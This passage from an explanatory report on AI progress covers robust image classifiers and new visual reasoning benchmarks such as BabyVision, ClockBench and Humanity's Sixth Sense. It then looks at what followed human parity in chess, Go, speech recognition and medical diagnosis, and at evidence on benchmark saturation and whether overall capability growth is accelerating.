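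Networks that resist altered images are less accurate on unaltered ones. The leaderboard's most robust ImageNet network scores 78.80% on unaltered photographs, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison. Part of that gap comes from weaker designs. Robust networks score 8.5 points lower on average than ordinarily trained networks of the same design. The loss of accuracy has been shrinking, as the average score of new robust ImageNet networks on unaltered photographs rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024.

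### Whether robust networks judge as people do

A network could pass these tests and still put the boundary between categories in a different place than people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers gave conflicting answers, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the same two answers.

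Each of the four classifiers in the study agreed with people about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. Each choice a person made agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers being compared, so the average had to be 50%. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than its rivals. Testing 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures gives a fairer comparison. They matched individual participants' choices 67.3% of the time, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time.

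## Visual tasks beyond naming objects

The tests described so far only require a model to name what a picture shows. People also use sight to follow one cable through a tangle, read a dial or judge whether a car will fit into a parking space. Multimodal models such as GPT-4o can attempt all of these tasks. Between September 2025 and October 2026, researchers released three tests on which the best model initially scored about 40 to 76 points below people. Newer models have since closed about 70% of the gap on the two older tests.

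### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model works on vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words or parts of words. To use a picture, a multimodal model has to convert it into vectors of the same kind. A common design does this in four steps:

1. A program resizes the picture and cuts it into square patches, often 16 pixels wide.
2. An image encoder, usually a Vision Transformer, turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the patches around it.
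3. A small connecting network merges neighbouring patches, typically four at a time, and converts the result into the format of the language model's word vectors.
4. The language model receives these vectors together with the question and writes its answer piece by piece.

A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 4,096 patches, which merge into 1,024 vectors. Each vector covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture.

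Detail can be lost at several points. Resizing removes some before the encoder runs, and the problem is worse for video. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, that model accepts 256,000 tokens (the units that the vectors represent) of text, images and video at once. At 1,024 tokens per frame, about 250 frames would fill it, so long videos have to lose frames or sharpness. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose by 17.9 points when they gave it up to 500 frames of a video instead of 10.

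The encoder can also lose detail. Many encoders, like CLIP, learned from captions, and a caption may mention a clock without giving the time. The tip of an hour hand 80 pixels long moves only about 21 pixels in half an hour, less than the width of the square that one vector covers. The language model can distinguish half past three from four o'clock only if the encoder has learned to record this shift.

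Some researchers think the main loss of visual information occurs when models put a picture into words before reasoning about it. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this a "verbalization bottleneck", because the models lose whatever words cannot express. In one of their puzzles, tangled lines lead from three pieces of rubbish to three coloured bins. Google's Gemini 3 Pro described a route in words (left, down, along the bottom) and switched to the wrong line at a crossing.

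This diagnosis comes from reading selected failures, and it is probably too strong. The picture's vectors remain available while the model writes, so the model does not have to work from a description alone. Reasoning in writing also has mixed effects. On BabyVision, the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2% in the version that reasons first and 19.5% in the version that answers directly. On clock faces, the reasoning version scored 14.4% and the direct version scored 39.4%.

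### Puzzles that children can solve

BabyVision tests skills that people acquire before or alongside language. Chen and colleagues consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard vision tests, picked about 100 puzzles as examples and collected some 4,000 similar pictures from the web. Annotators wrote the questions, and two independent experts had to agree on each answer. The 388 questions that remained cover four skills: telling near-identical shapes apart, following lines, picturing objects in three dimensions and completing patterns. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1%.

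In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On a sample of 20 questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the average three-year-old but about 20 points lower than six-year-olds, though all the children came from one school. Its accuracy varied widely by skill. It chose the correct side view of a three-dimensional object 66.7% of the time, compared with 93.8% for adults. It correctly counted stacked blocks, some of them hidden, 20.5% of the time, while the adults made no mistakes.

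Larger models did only a little better. Among the Qwen3-VL models that reason in writing, the score rose from 14.6% with 4 billion weights to 22.2% with 235 billion. Chen and colleagues concluded that progress might require new designs that preserve visual information throughout the reasoning.

They also tested models that answer by drawing on the picture instead of using words. The best of these, Google's NanoBanana-Pro, solved 18.3% of 280 adapted puzzles and none of the mazes. This score is not comparable with the others, but it suggests that relying on words is not the only obstacle.

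By November 2026 the best reported score was 82.0%, apparently from Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba (2026) launched on August 3, so the rise may have taken only seven months. The best model makes 64% fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro did in January, and adults' lead has shrunk from 44 points to 12.

### Reading a clock

Alek Safar released ClockBench in September 2025. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that Safar drew 180 clocks from scratch so that models could not have seen them in training. The clocks have 36 different faces, with Roman or Arabic numerals and varying orientations. A model first has to decide whether a clock shows a possible time and, if so, read it. Three further questions involve adding time, turning a hand and converting to another time zone.

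Five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, and the best of 11 models read 13.3%. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* that the median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model.

IPTC (2026), a research centre at the Technical University of Madrid, divides clock reading into finding the hands, judging their directions and converting the directions into a time. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* traces many errors to judging direction. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels on the scale, but their accuracy fell sharply when the pointer stopped short. An hour hand usually stops short of the numerals, so the model has to extend the hand's line outwards. The same weakness would affect how models read pressure gauges and speedometers.

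Scores still rose quickly. An undated copy of the ClockBench leaderboard, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, lists Qwen3-VL first at 39.4% and people at 90.7%. By March 2026, Stanford HAI listed GPT-5.4 first at 50.6%, and by mid-September GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7%. OpenAI's two leading entries both ran at high reasoning settings, so reasoning in words no longer seems to prevent a model from reading clocks fairly well.

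### Inferring what a picture implies

The third test, Humanity's Sixth Sense, measures whether a model can infer things that a scene implies but doesn't show. Researchers at the data company Scale AI and the AI company Elorian released it on October 8, 2026. It has 522 tasks, 288 with images and 234 with video clips. In one, the model has to work out the wind direction from a flag. In others, it has to work out whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why somebody stopped running after a bus.

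Models answer in their own words, and another model, Claude Opus 5, checks each answer against points that people wrote in advance. An answer counts only if it meets every point. Two other models graded a sample of the answers and agreed with Claude Opus 5 more than 95% of the time. When GPT-6 Astra answered without seeing the pictures, its score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, so guessing from the question explains little of its success.

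Twenty people scored 93.1%. That figure is high partly because Guo and colleagues kept only the tasks on which every reviewer agreed, which were 15% of the 3,466 that annotators had written. This makes the answers more reliable but removes the scenes that people would have disagreed about.

GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, the best of 25 models at launch. By late October Scale Labs ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%, but its lead was well within the margin of error of about four points. Models did worst on social questions, averaging 24.4% compared with 34.1% on the rest.

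Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53%, the model had misjudged something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. In 41%, it had failed to infer something hidden, and 5% were logical errors. Different models also tended to fail for the same reason.

Some of these errors are close to the correct answer. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes an example with a landscape painting in which a traveller walks along a track. Three leading models answered on every attempt that the traveller had entered from the lower-left side, while the reference answer is the bottom edge.

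### Zooming, cropping and measuring

Models can re-examine an unclear picture if they have tools for enlarging and measuring it. Guo and colleagues ran models on 388 of the Sixth Sense tasks inside Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a model write and execute code. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3%, though it typically needed 72 steps per task. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%, the highest score in the study.

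The tools mainly helped models notice clues they had missed and identify objects correctly. They did not help with depth, since enlarging a photograph adds no information about distance. Models often took two things that overlap in the image to be lined up in space, and the number of these errors only fell from 102 to 101.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) applies the same idea to scientific images, such as charts of cell measurements and gels that separate proteins by weight. Models attempt each of 161 tasks three times, with tools, and receive credit only if all three answers are right. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, and GPT-6 Astra had 63%. The benchmark has no human score for comparison, and many tasks require scientific knowledge as well as visual skill.

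Inspecting an image more did not reliably improve a model's answer. In one task, models had to estimate the weight of a faint protein spot. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and answered correctly after six turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 views, but apparently measured from the printed label instead of the spot.

Requiring three correct answers also shows how inconsistently some models solve the same task. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% of them every time. Published scores are usually based on a single attempt per question, which would make the two models look more alike than they are.

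### How quickly the gaps close

Progress on tests with different starting points is easier to compare as the share of the original gap that models have closed:

share closed = (latest score − first score) / (human score − first score)

For BabyVision this is (82.0 − 49.7) / (94.1 − 49.7), or 73%. The table uses the later human score for ClockBench, 90.7%.

| Test | Best score at launch | Latest best score | People | Gap closed | Per month |
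|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClockBench | 13.3% (September 2025) | 66.7% (September 2026) | 90.7% | 69% | 6% |
| BabyVision | 49.7% (January 2026) | 82.0% (by November 2026) | 94.1% | 73% | 7% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 53.6% (October 2026) | 55.4% (October 2026) | 93.1% | 5% | too early |

If the BabyVision score dates from August, the gap closed by about 10% a month. On ImageNet, models took about four and a half years to get from the first contest winner's score to Karpathy's, closing about 2% of the gap a month. The visual gaps of 2025 and 2026 are therefore closing at least three times as fast. The comparison somewhat favors the newer models, because they had years of general training before these tests, whereas the first ImageNet programs started with hand-designed rules.

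A monthly rate like this is a poor basis for a forecast. On ClockBench, models gained 37 points in the first six months and 16 in the next six. If they kept up the year's average pace, they would match people around February 2027. But the results fit about as well with models closing a similar share of the remaining gap in each period (48% in the first half-year, 40% in the second). In that case the gap halves every seven months, and the best model would still be a point behind in the spring of 2029.

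There are other reasons for caution. The clocks that models still misread are probably harder than average, because the easiest problems are usually fixed first. The best score also rises partly because more models take the test. ClockBench had results for 11 models at launch and 36 a year later. With only 180 clocks, a score near 67% has a standard error of 3.5 points. Models could pass the human score or stall below it.

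### General ability or training for the test

The fast gains could mean that models are getting better at seeing in general, or that developers train for each published test while untested weaknesses remain.

Illingworth takes the second view of ClockBench. A clock face has a right answer, and anyone can produce as many labelled examples as they like, so the gap shrank once somebody turned clock reading into a benchmark. The same is true of mazes and block puzzles. Models' uneven results fit this explanation, since their rankings should agree more closely if one general ability drove all the scores. Gemini 3 Pro led BabyVision in January but scored 28.9% on the ClockBench leaderboard, where the direct version of Qwen3-VL came first despite scoring 19.5% on BabyVision. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Illingworth reports as the leader on clocks, scored only 30.0% on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

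Training on similar questions is less effective than this argument implies, at least on a small scale. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 extra BabyVision-style puzzles and trained a Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion weights on them, rewarding correct answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, and its accuracy at following lines fell slightly. This suggests that a modest amount of targeted training would not have produced the 82.0%, though a large developer might have reached it with a bigger model and far more puzzles.

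The 40-point gap on Humanity's Sixth Sense is weak evidence that earlier gains were narrow. Researchers have little reason to publish a test that models already pass, so any new test is likely to start with a large gap, whether or not general ability has improved.

A better check is to compare older and newer models on questions that none of them could have trained on. Guo and colleagues tested all 25 models before releasing the questions, so their launch results allow this comparison.

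| Model family | Scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense, from older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 23.5% (4.8), 30.5% (5), 44.6% (5.5) |
| GPT Sol | 30.0% (5.6), 31.2% (6), 46.6% (6.1) |
| Gemini Flash | 32.6% (3.5), 31.9% (3.6), 39.8% (3.7), 41.6% (3.8) |
| Muse Spark | 24.5% (1.2), 37.4% (1.3) |
| GPT Luna | 21.6% (5.6), 21.0% (6) |

In four of the five families, the newest version is clearly better than the oldest. Claude Opus gained 21 points over two updates. Some of the photographs and clips may have been in the training data, since they came from public collections, but the questions were new. Training for this particular test can't easily explain these gains, so at least part of the improvement in vision is general. Not every release brings an improvement, as GPT Luna shows, and some of the gains may come from better reasoning as well as better vision.

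Slightly altered versions of familiar tasks would show how far each skill extends. For example, the result of the experiment with shortened pointers favours the narrower reading, because a model that had learned to judge direction in general would not depend so heavily on where the pointer ends. Google DeepMind applied a similar principle in November 2026 in Humanity's First Exam, which checks whether models answer simple questions consistently when the wording or details change slightly (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*).

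General visual ability is therefore rising, but probably more slowly than the monthly rates for ClockBench and BabyVision suggest. Testing models on a second set of BabyVision puzzles, collected in the same way as the first, would show how much of the 82.0% score carries over to new puzzles, as ImageNet-V2 did for ImageNet scores.

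## What followed human parity in other tasks

Models still score below people on the newest visual tests, so evidence of what happens after parity comes from older tasks. Chess programs passed the highest human rating 20 years ago, a Go program beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and Microsoft announced the same year that its speech recogniser had matched professional transcribers. Chess and Go programs then became far stronger than any person. Speech recognition errors also kept falling, but faults in the test hid much of the progress.

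### Why human level might be a stopping point

The main reason to expect gains to stop at human parity is that people often supply the answers treated as correct. A program trained to copy human decisions also copies the mistakes that people share, and a test with a human answer key counts a better answer as an error. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance" of such systems.

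Scores could also level off because researchers stop trying to raise them, even when they are still well below the task's limit. Beating people makes news, but a further percentage point rarely does, so researchers move to tests with more room for improvement. The ImageNet organisers retired their classification contest two years after machines passed Karpathy's score.

The first reason no longer applies when the rules of a game or later events decide what is correct. In a game, a program can also practise against itself, so its opponent improves as the program does. Even when people provide the answers, a program can learn from many of them and make fewer mistakes than a typical person.

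### Chess since Deep Blue

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which they calculate from the results of games. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Ratings have no maximum, so with steady progress they don't have to level off the way a percentage does as it nears 100%.

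IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not prove a higher rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the point when programs passed the best human players to 2006. That year, a program called Rybka reached 2902 on the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests programs on ordinary computers. The highest human rating ever is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Programs had taken about 49 years to go from beginner level to passing the best humans.

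Chess programs kept improving at a similar pace after they surpassed human players. The top program's rating rose by about 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006 and by about 48 a year from 2006 to 2020, when it reached 3573. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found very regular progress between 1984 and 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 that came partly from faster computers.

Progress in computer chess later slowed, after programs had been ahead of people for 15 years. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish, the leading free program. With the longest thinking time, Stockfish gained 297 points between November 2016 and October 2021, or about 60 a year, but only 59 over the next four years, or about 14 a year.

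Some of this slowdown comes from how people test chess programs. In *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (Wolfgang and Banks, 2024), Banks explains that top programs draw most of their games when they start from balanced positions. Two programs that nearly always draw get nearly the same rating, even if one is better. This resembles saturation on ImageNet, where faulty labels hide differences between strong models.

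Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026) avoids some of the draws by starting from positions that favour White. From these positions, Stockfish 18 was 64 points stronger than Stockfish 16, compared with 20 to 44 points on Computer Chess Index, depending on thinking time. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, was another 30 points stronger. Even so, 63% of Pohl's 27,000 games ended in draws, and Black won only 40 games.

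It has also become hard to say how far ahead of people the programs are, since they now play almost entirely against each other. Pohl calls their ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, because they no longer correspond to human ratings.

### Go and learning without human games

Go programs improved much faster after they surpassed human players. The table gives the ratings that Silver and colleagues calculated for four versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo.

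| Program | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | 5,185 |

The highest human Go rating on record as of May 2024 was 3,877, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, a gain made within about a year and a half. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) puts the average gain for Go programs since the 1970s at 84 points a year.

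More powerful hardware cannot explain the jump. The same paper estimates that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 246 points, so a gain of 1,446 would take roughly 750,000 times as much computing power. AlphaGo Zero played on four of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee had used 48.

The main change was in how the program learned. Earlier versions began by imitating human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and improved by repeating four steps:

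1. The network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search program explores about 1,600 continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict both the search program's choices and the winner.

AlphaGo Zero's network learns from a search that always plays somewhat better than the network does alone. In the final version, the network was rated 3,055 when it played its first choice every time and 5,185 with the search. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

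Silver and colleagues compared their self-taught network with a second network of the same design, trained to predict the moves of human experts. The second network was stronger at first. It remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of training.

However, human examples mainly limit programs that have no other source of feedback. AlphaGo Lee learned from human games first and still beat Lee Sedol, because it had also improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Master, which used human data but almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero, was only 327 Elo points weaker.

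Later ratings reveal little about whether Go programs are still improving. The 2024 paper rates KataGo, an open-source program, at about 5,100 when it searches 4,096 positions per move, close to AlphaGo Zero's rating seven years earlier. But the two ratings come from different sets of opponents, and KataGo can search more positions than that. The paper mainly examines whether such programs can resist opponents trained to exploit their weaknesses, which ratings from ordinary games do not measure.

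### Speech recognition and a faulty answer key

The standard test of conversational speech recognition uses recorded American telephone calls. In one part, Switchboard, strangers discuss a set topic, and in the other, CallHome, friends and relatives talk freely. The word error rate compares a transcript with a reference that people wrote:

word error rate = (inserted + deleted + substituted words) / words in the reference

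In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported that Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. A few months later, in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), IBM researchers reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard for the best transcriber they tested, and concluded that machines had not yet reached parity. The two human error rates on Switchboard differ by 0.8 points, eight times Microsoft's lead, so the date of parity depends on which people the system is compared with, as it does on ImageNet.

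Machines soon passed both figures. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported another record for IBM and described it as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". By 2022 the best published error rate on Switchboard was 4.3%, about a quarter lower than Microsoft's in 2016.

Part of the remaining error on the Switchboard speech recognition benchmark came from mistakes in the reference transcripts. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to correct them. The linguist could consult transcripts from four human transcription services but none made by machines. Most of the corrections restored contractions, because a program had expanded every one, changing "I'm" to "I am", for example. The corrected transcripts cut the error rate of IBM's system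 from 4.4% to 2.7%, and changes to the scoring rules, such as ignoring "uh-huh", cut it to 2.3%.

On the corrected test, the two best human services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, about twice that of IBM's system. The comparison favours the machine somewhat. IBM's system received the recordings already cut into short stretches of speech, and most of the speakers also appear in the training data. People also tend to leave out stutters and filler words, and these omissions count as errors. IBM's lead was smaller when counting only the words written down, of which 1.9% were wrong for its system and 2.5% for the best human service.

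Cheap commercial transcription systems had also come close to human accuracy. Microsoft's public service had an error rate of 4.5% and cost 3.3 cents a minute, while the two best human services charged $1.25 and $2.75. But 3.6% of the words Microsoft's service wrote down were wrong, a higher share than for any of the four human services.

### Beating one expert by learning from many

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye from high blood sugar. Doctors diagnose it from photographs, so it is the closest of these tasks to ImageNet. Johnson collected results for AI Impacts in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a doctor or program detects, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears.

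| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Program from 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Program from 2007 | 86% | 77% |
| Program from 2013 | 97% | 59% |
| Google's program, late 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82% | 95% |

Johnson concludes that programs started just below the experts and took around ten years to match them, but the dates on the page, 1996 and 2016, are 20 years apart. The studies used different photographs, so the weaker results in between do not show that programs got worse. With the settings in the table, Google's program missed 2.5 of every 100 diseased cases, while the doctors missed 18, but it raised slightly more false alarms. These results end at parity, so they do not show whether progress continued afterwards.

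They do show how a program can beat experts when experts provide the answers. The correct diagnosis in these studies was usually the combined opinion of several specialists, which tends to be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose each specialist is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority of three is then right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

and the majority of seven is right 99.7% of the time. A program that learned to predict the majority's verdict would make far fewer mistakes than a single specialist. It does not even need a panel's verdict on every training picture, because one doctor's random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of examples.

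Pooling specialists' opinions raises the limit above one expert but does not remove it, because mistakes that the specialists share do not cancel out. If 5% of the photographs mislead nearly everyone, the panel is wrong on those too, and the program learns the same mistakes, which then count as correct on the test.

A later medical comparison relied less on opinion. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

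The 47-point gap is strong evidence that machines don't have to stop near human level. But the physicians were generalists, who in practice would usually consult specialists on such difficult cases. The study shows that a system can far outperform individual generalists, but not how it compares with a hospital team.

Machines have only just caught up with people in forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on Metaculus, a site that scores predictions once the outcome is known. On questions from May to August 2026, the human team led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points a year before that. Forecasts are scored against what happens rather than human judgment, so machines could move well ahead of people, though nobody knows how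 much of the future is predictable.

### Which benchmarks last longest

A chess rating can keep rising because programs always have new opponents. Most AI tests instead have a fixed set of questions, and in time the best models all score about the same. Akhtar and colleagues looked for features that delay this in 60 language benchmarks. Their saturation index rises towards 1 as the top scores become harder to tell apart. For *n* questions, with best score *s*₁ and fifth-best score *s*₅, it is

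index = exp(−*R*²)

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. These categories depend heavily on the formula's settings. Replacing √*n* with *n* leaves only 18% of the benchmarks in the same category, although their ranking changes much less.

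Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those from the past two years. The trend with age was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the features together. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of a similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice did not help either. Multilingual tests seemed to last longer, mainly because they were 16 months newer on average.

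Large tests have an advantage partly because of how the index is calculated. If the best model scores 91% and the fifth-best 89%, the index is 0.93 with 1,000 questions and 0.49 with 100,000. The advantage is real, since a larger test measures small differences more precisely, but it does not mean that models take longer to master the task.

The study does not test whether scores cluster around human level. The link with age suggests another cause, that developers spend years improving their models against the same questions. ImageNet's plateau is unsurprising given both its age and its reliance on crowd workers.

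### Where the right answers come from

The source of the answers explains much of the difference between these tasks.

| Task | What decides the right answer | What followed parity |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rules of the game | About 48 points a year for 14 years, then slower gains |
| Go | Rules of the game | 1,446 points in about a year and a half |
| Forecasting | Later events | Too early to tell |
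| Difficult diagnoses | The patient's final diagnosis | A large lead over generalists |
| Speech recognition | Transcripts that people wrote | Error fell by about a quarter, and by more on corrected transcripts |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Usually the combined opinion of specialists | The figures end at parity |
| ImageNet | Search terms that crowd workers checked | Error more than halved, then levelled off |

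Speech recognition is the task most like image classification. In both, machines passed the human baseline and kept improving until mistakes in the reference answers made up much of the remaining error. Correcting those mistakes showed that the best systems were better than their scores had implied.

ImageNet has no equivalent of self-play. In Go, a network can improve on its first guess at a move by searching further, because the rules determine which continuations win. Looking at a photograph again does not reveal whether the dog is a Norfolk or a Norwich terrier, so the label has to come from someone who knows, perhaps from the dog's pedigree. For some visual tasks, evidence from outside the image is available, such as a biopsy that later shows whether a mole was cancerous, and the labels can then be more accurate than those people assign by eye.

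Gains in chess also slowed, although the rules never changed, so feedback from outside human judgement does not guarantee continued progress. Progress can also slow before parity, as it did on altered CIFAR-10 pictures at about 15 points below human performance.

That example would never appear in the table, which includes only tasks on which machines have matched people, so the table cannot show how often machines reach parity. It is also a biased guide to what happens afterward, because long records exist mainly for tasks that somebody kept measuring. Volunteers still test new chess programs every few days, for example. Games also suit computers unusually well, since a program can play millions of them and learn the result of each one. Companies also choose which comparisons with people to publish. Apart from ImageNet, only chess, Go and speech recognition have a useful record after parity,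 and these are too few to establish that the source of feedback made the difference.

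## Whether machine learning as a whole is slowing or speeding up

ImageNet scores levelled off around 2021, and most of the other benchmarks that Stanford HAI tracks barely moved in 2022, but no general slowdown followed over the next four years. Models have since gone from failing nearly every question on some much harder tests to answering most of them correctly. Several measures suggest that progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2026, though it is less clear by how much. Most of the evidence comes from language, code and mathematics.

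### Records on harder tests

In language, the closest parallel to ImageNet is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, then only to 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

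Scores on newer tests kept climbing. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported that the best model answered 8% of its expert questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, but that model could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics test from Epoch AI, the best model scored about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

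| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 | 63.3% (2012) | 91.0% (2022) | 1.8 |
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | 90.2% (2025) | 2.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) | 3.5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 6.6 |

The last column allows for the ceiling at 100%, but it does not make the tests fully comparable. If all the questions on a test are about equally hard, a small improvement can take a model from failing most of them to passing most. ImageNet mixes very easy pictures with very hard ones, so the same improvement would raise a model's ImageNet score much less.

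### Joining many tests on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* handles this problem by estimating three kinds of number at once: the capability *C* of each model, the difficulty *D* of each test, and a slope *α* for how sharply scores on that test respond to capability. The expected score is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for ImageNet accuracy. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Take a test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. Models with capabilities of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 would score 18%, 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%. Each step is the same size, but the last one adds only four points.

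Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without release dates or training budgets. Nothing in the method forces capability to rise steadily, but among the leading models it rose steadily by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

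A straight line on this scale means compounding growth if each unit multiplies what a model can do, and some evidence suggests it does. The researchers compared capability with time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a set success rate. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with capability, with an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit). On the fitted line, a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long.

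Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute that time horizons are growing exponentially. They fitted an S-curve to the same kind of data and found that its steepest point had already passed, which would mean growth is slowing. Their objection is reasonable, but a fitted S-curve is as uncertain as a fitted error floor. Their paper also dates from February 2026, so it doesn't include most of that year's results.

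The scale also yields an estimate of algorithmic progress. Within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose members share a training method, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 a year. The saving in compute is therefore

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

For comparison, the ImageNet estimate of a nine-month doubling time gives about 2.5 times a year. The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50, because the three families gave different slopes. It also assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments call into question.

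*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the leading models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. This is just short of the paper's threshold of a twofold change. The method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress on three of four measures, starting around when companies introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train these models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that succeed. The fourth measure, based on a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of task. If so, progress since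 2024 sped up only in the skills that developers trained for.

### The fall in pretraining loss

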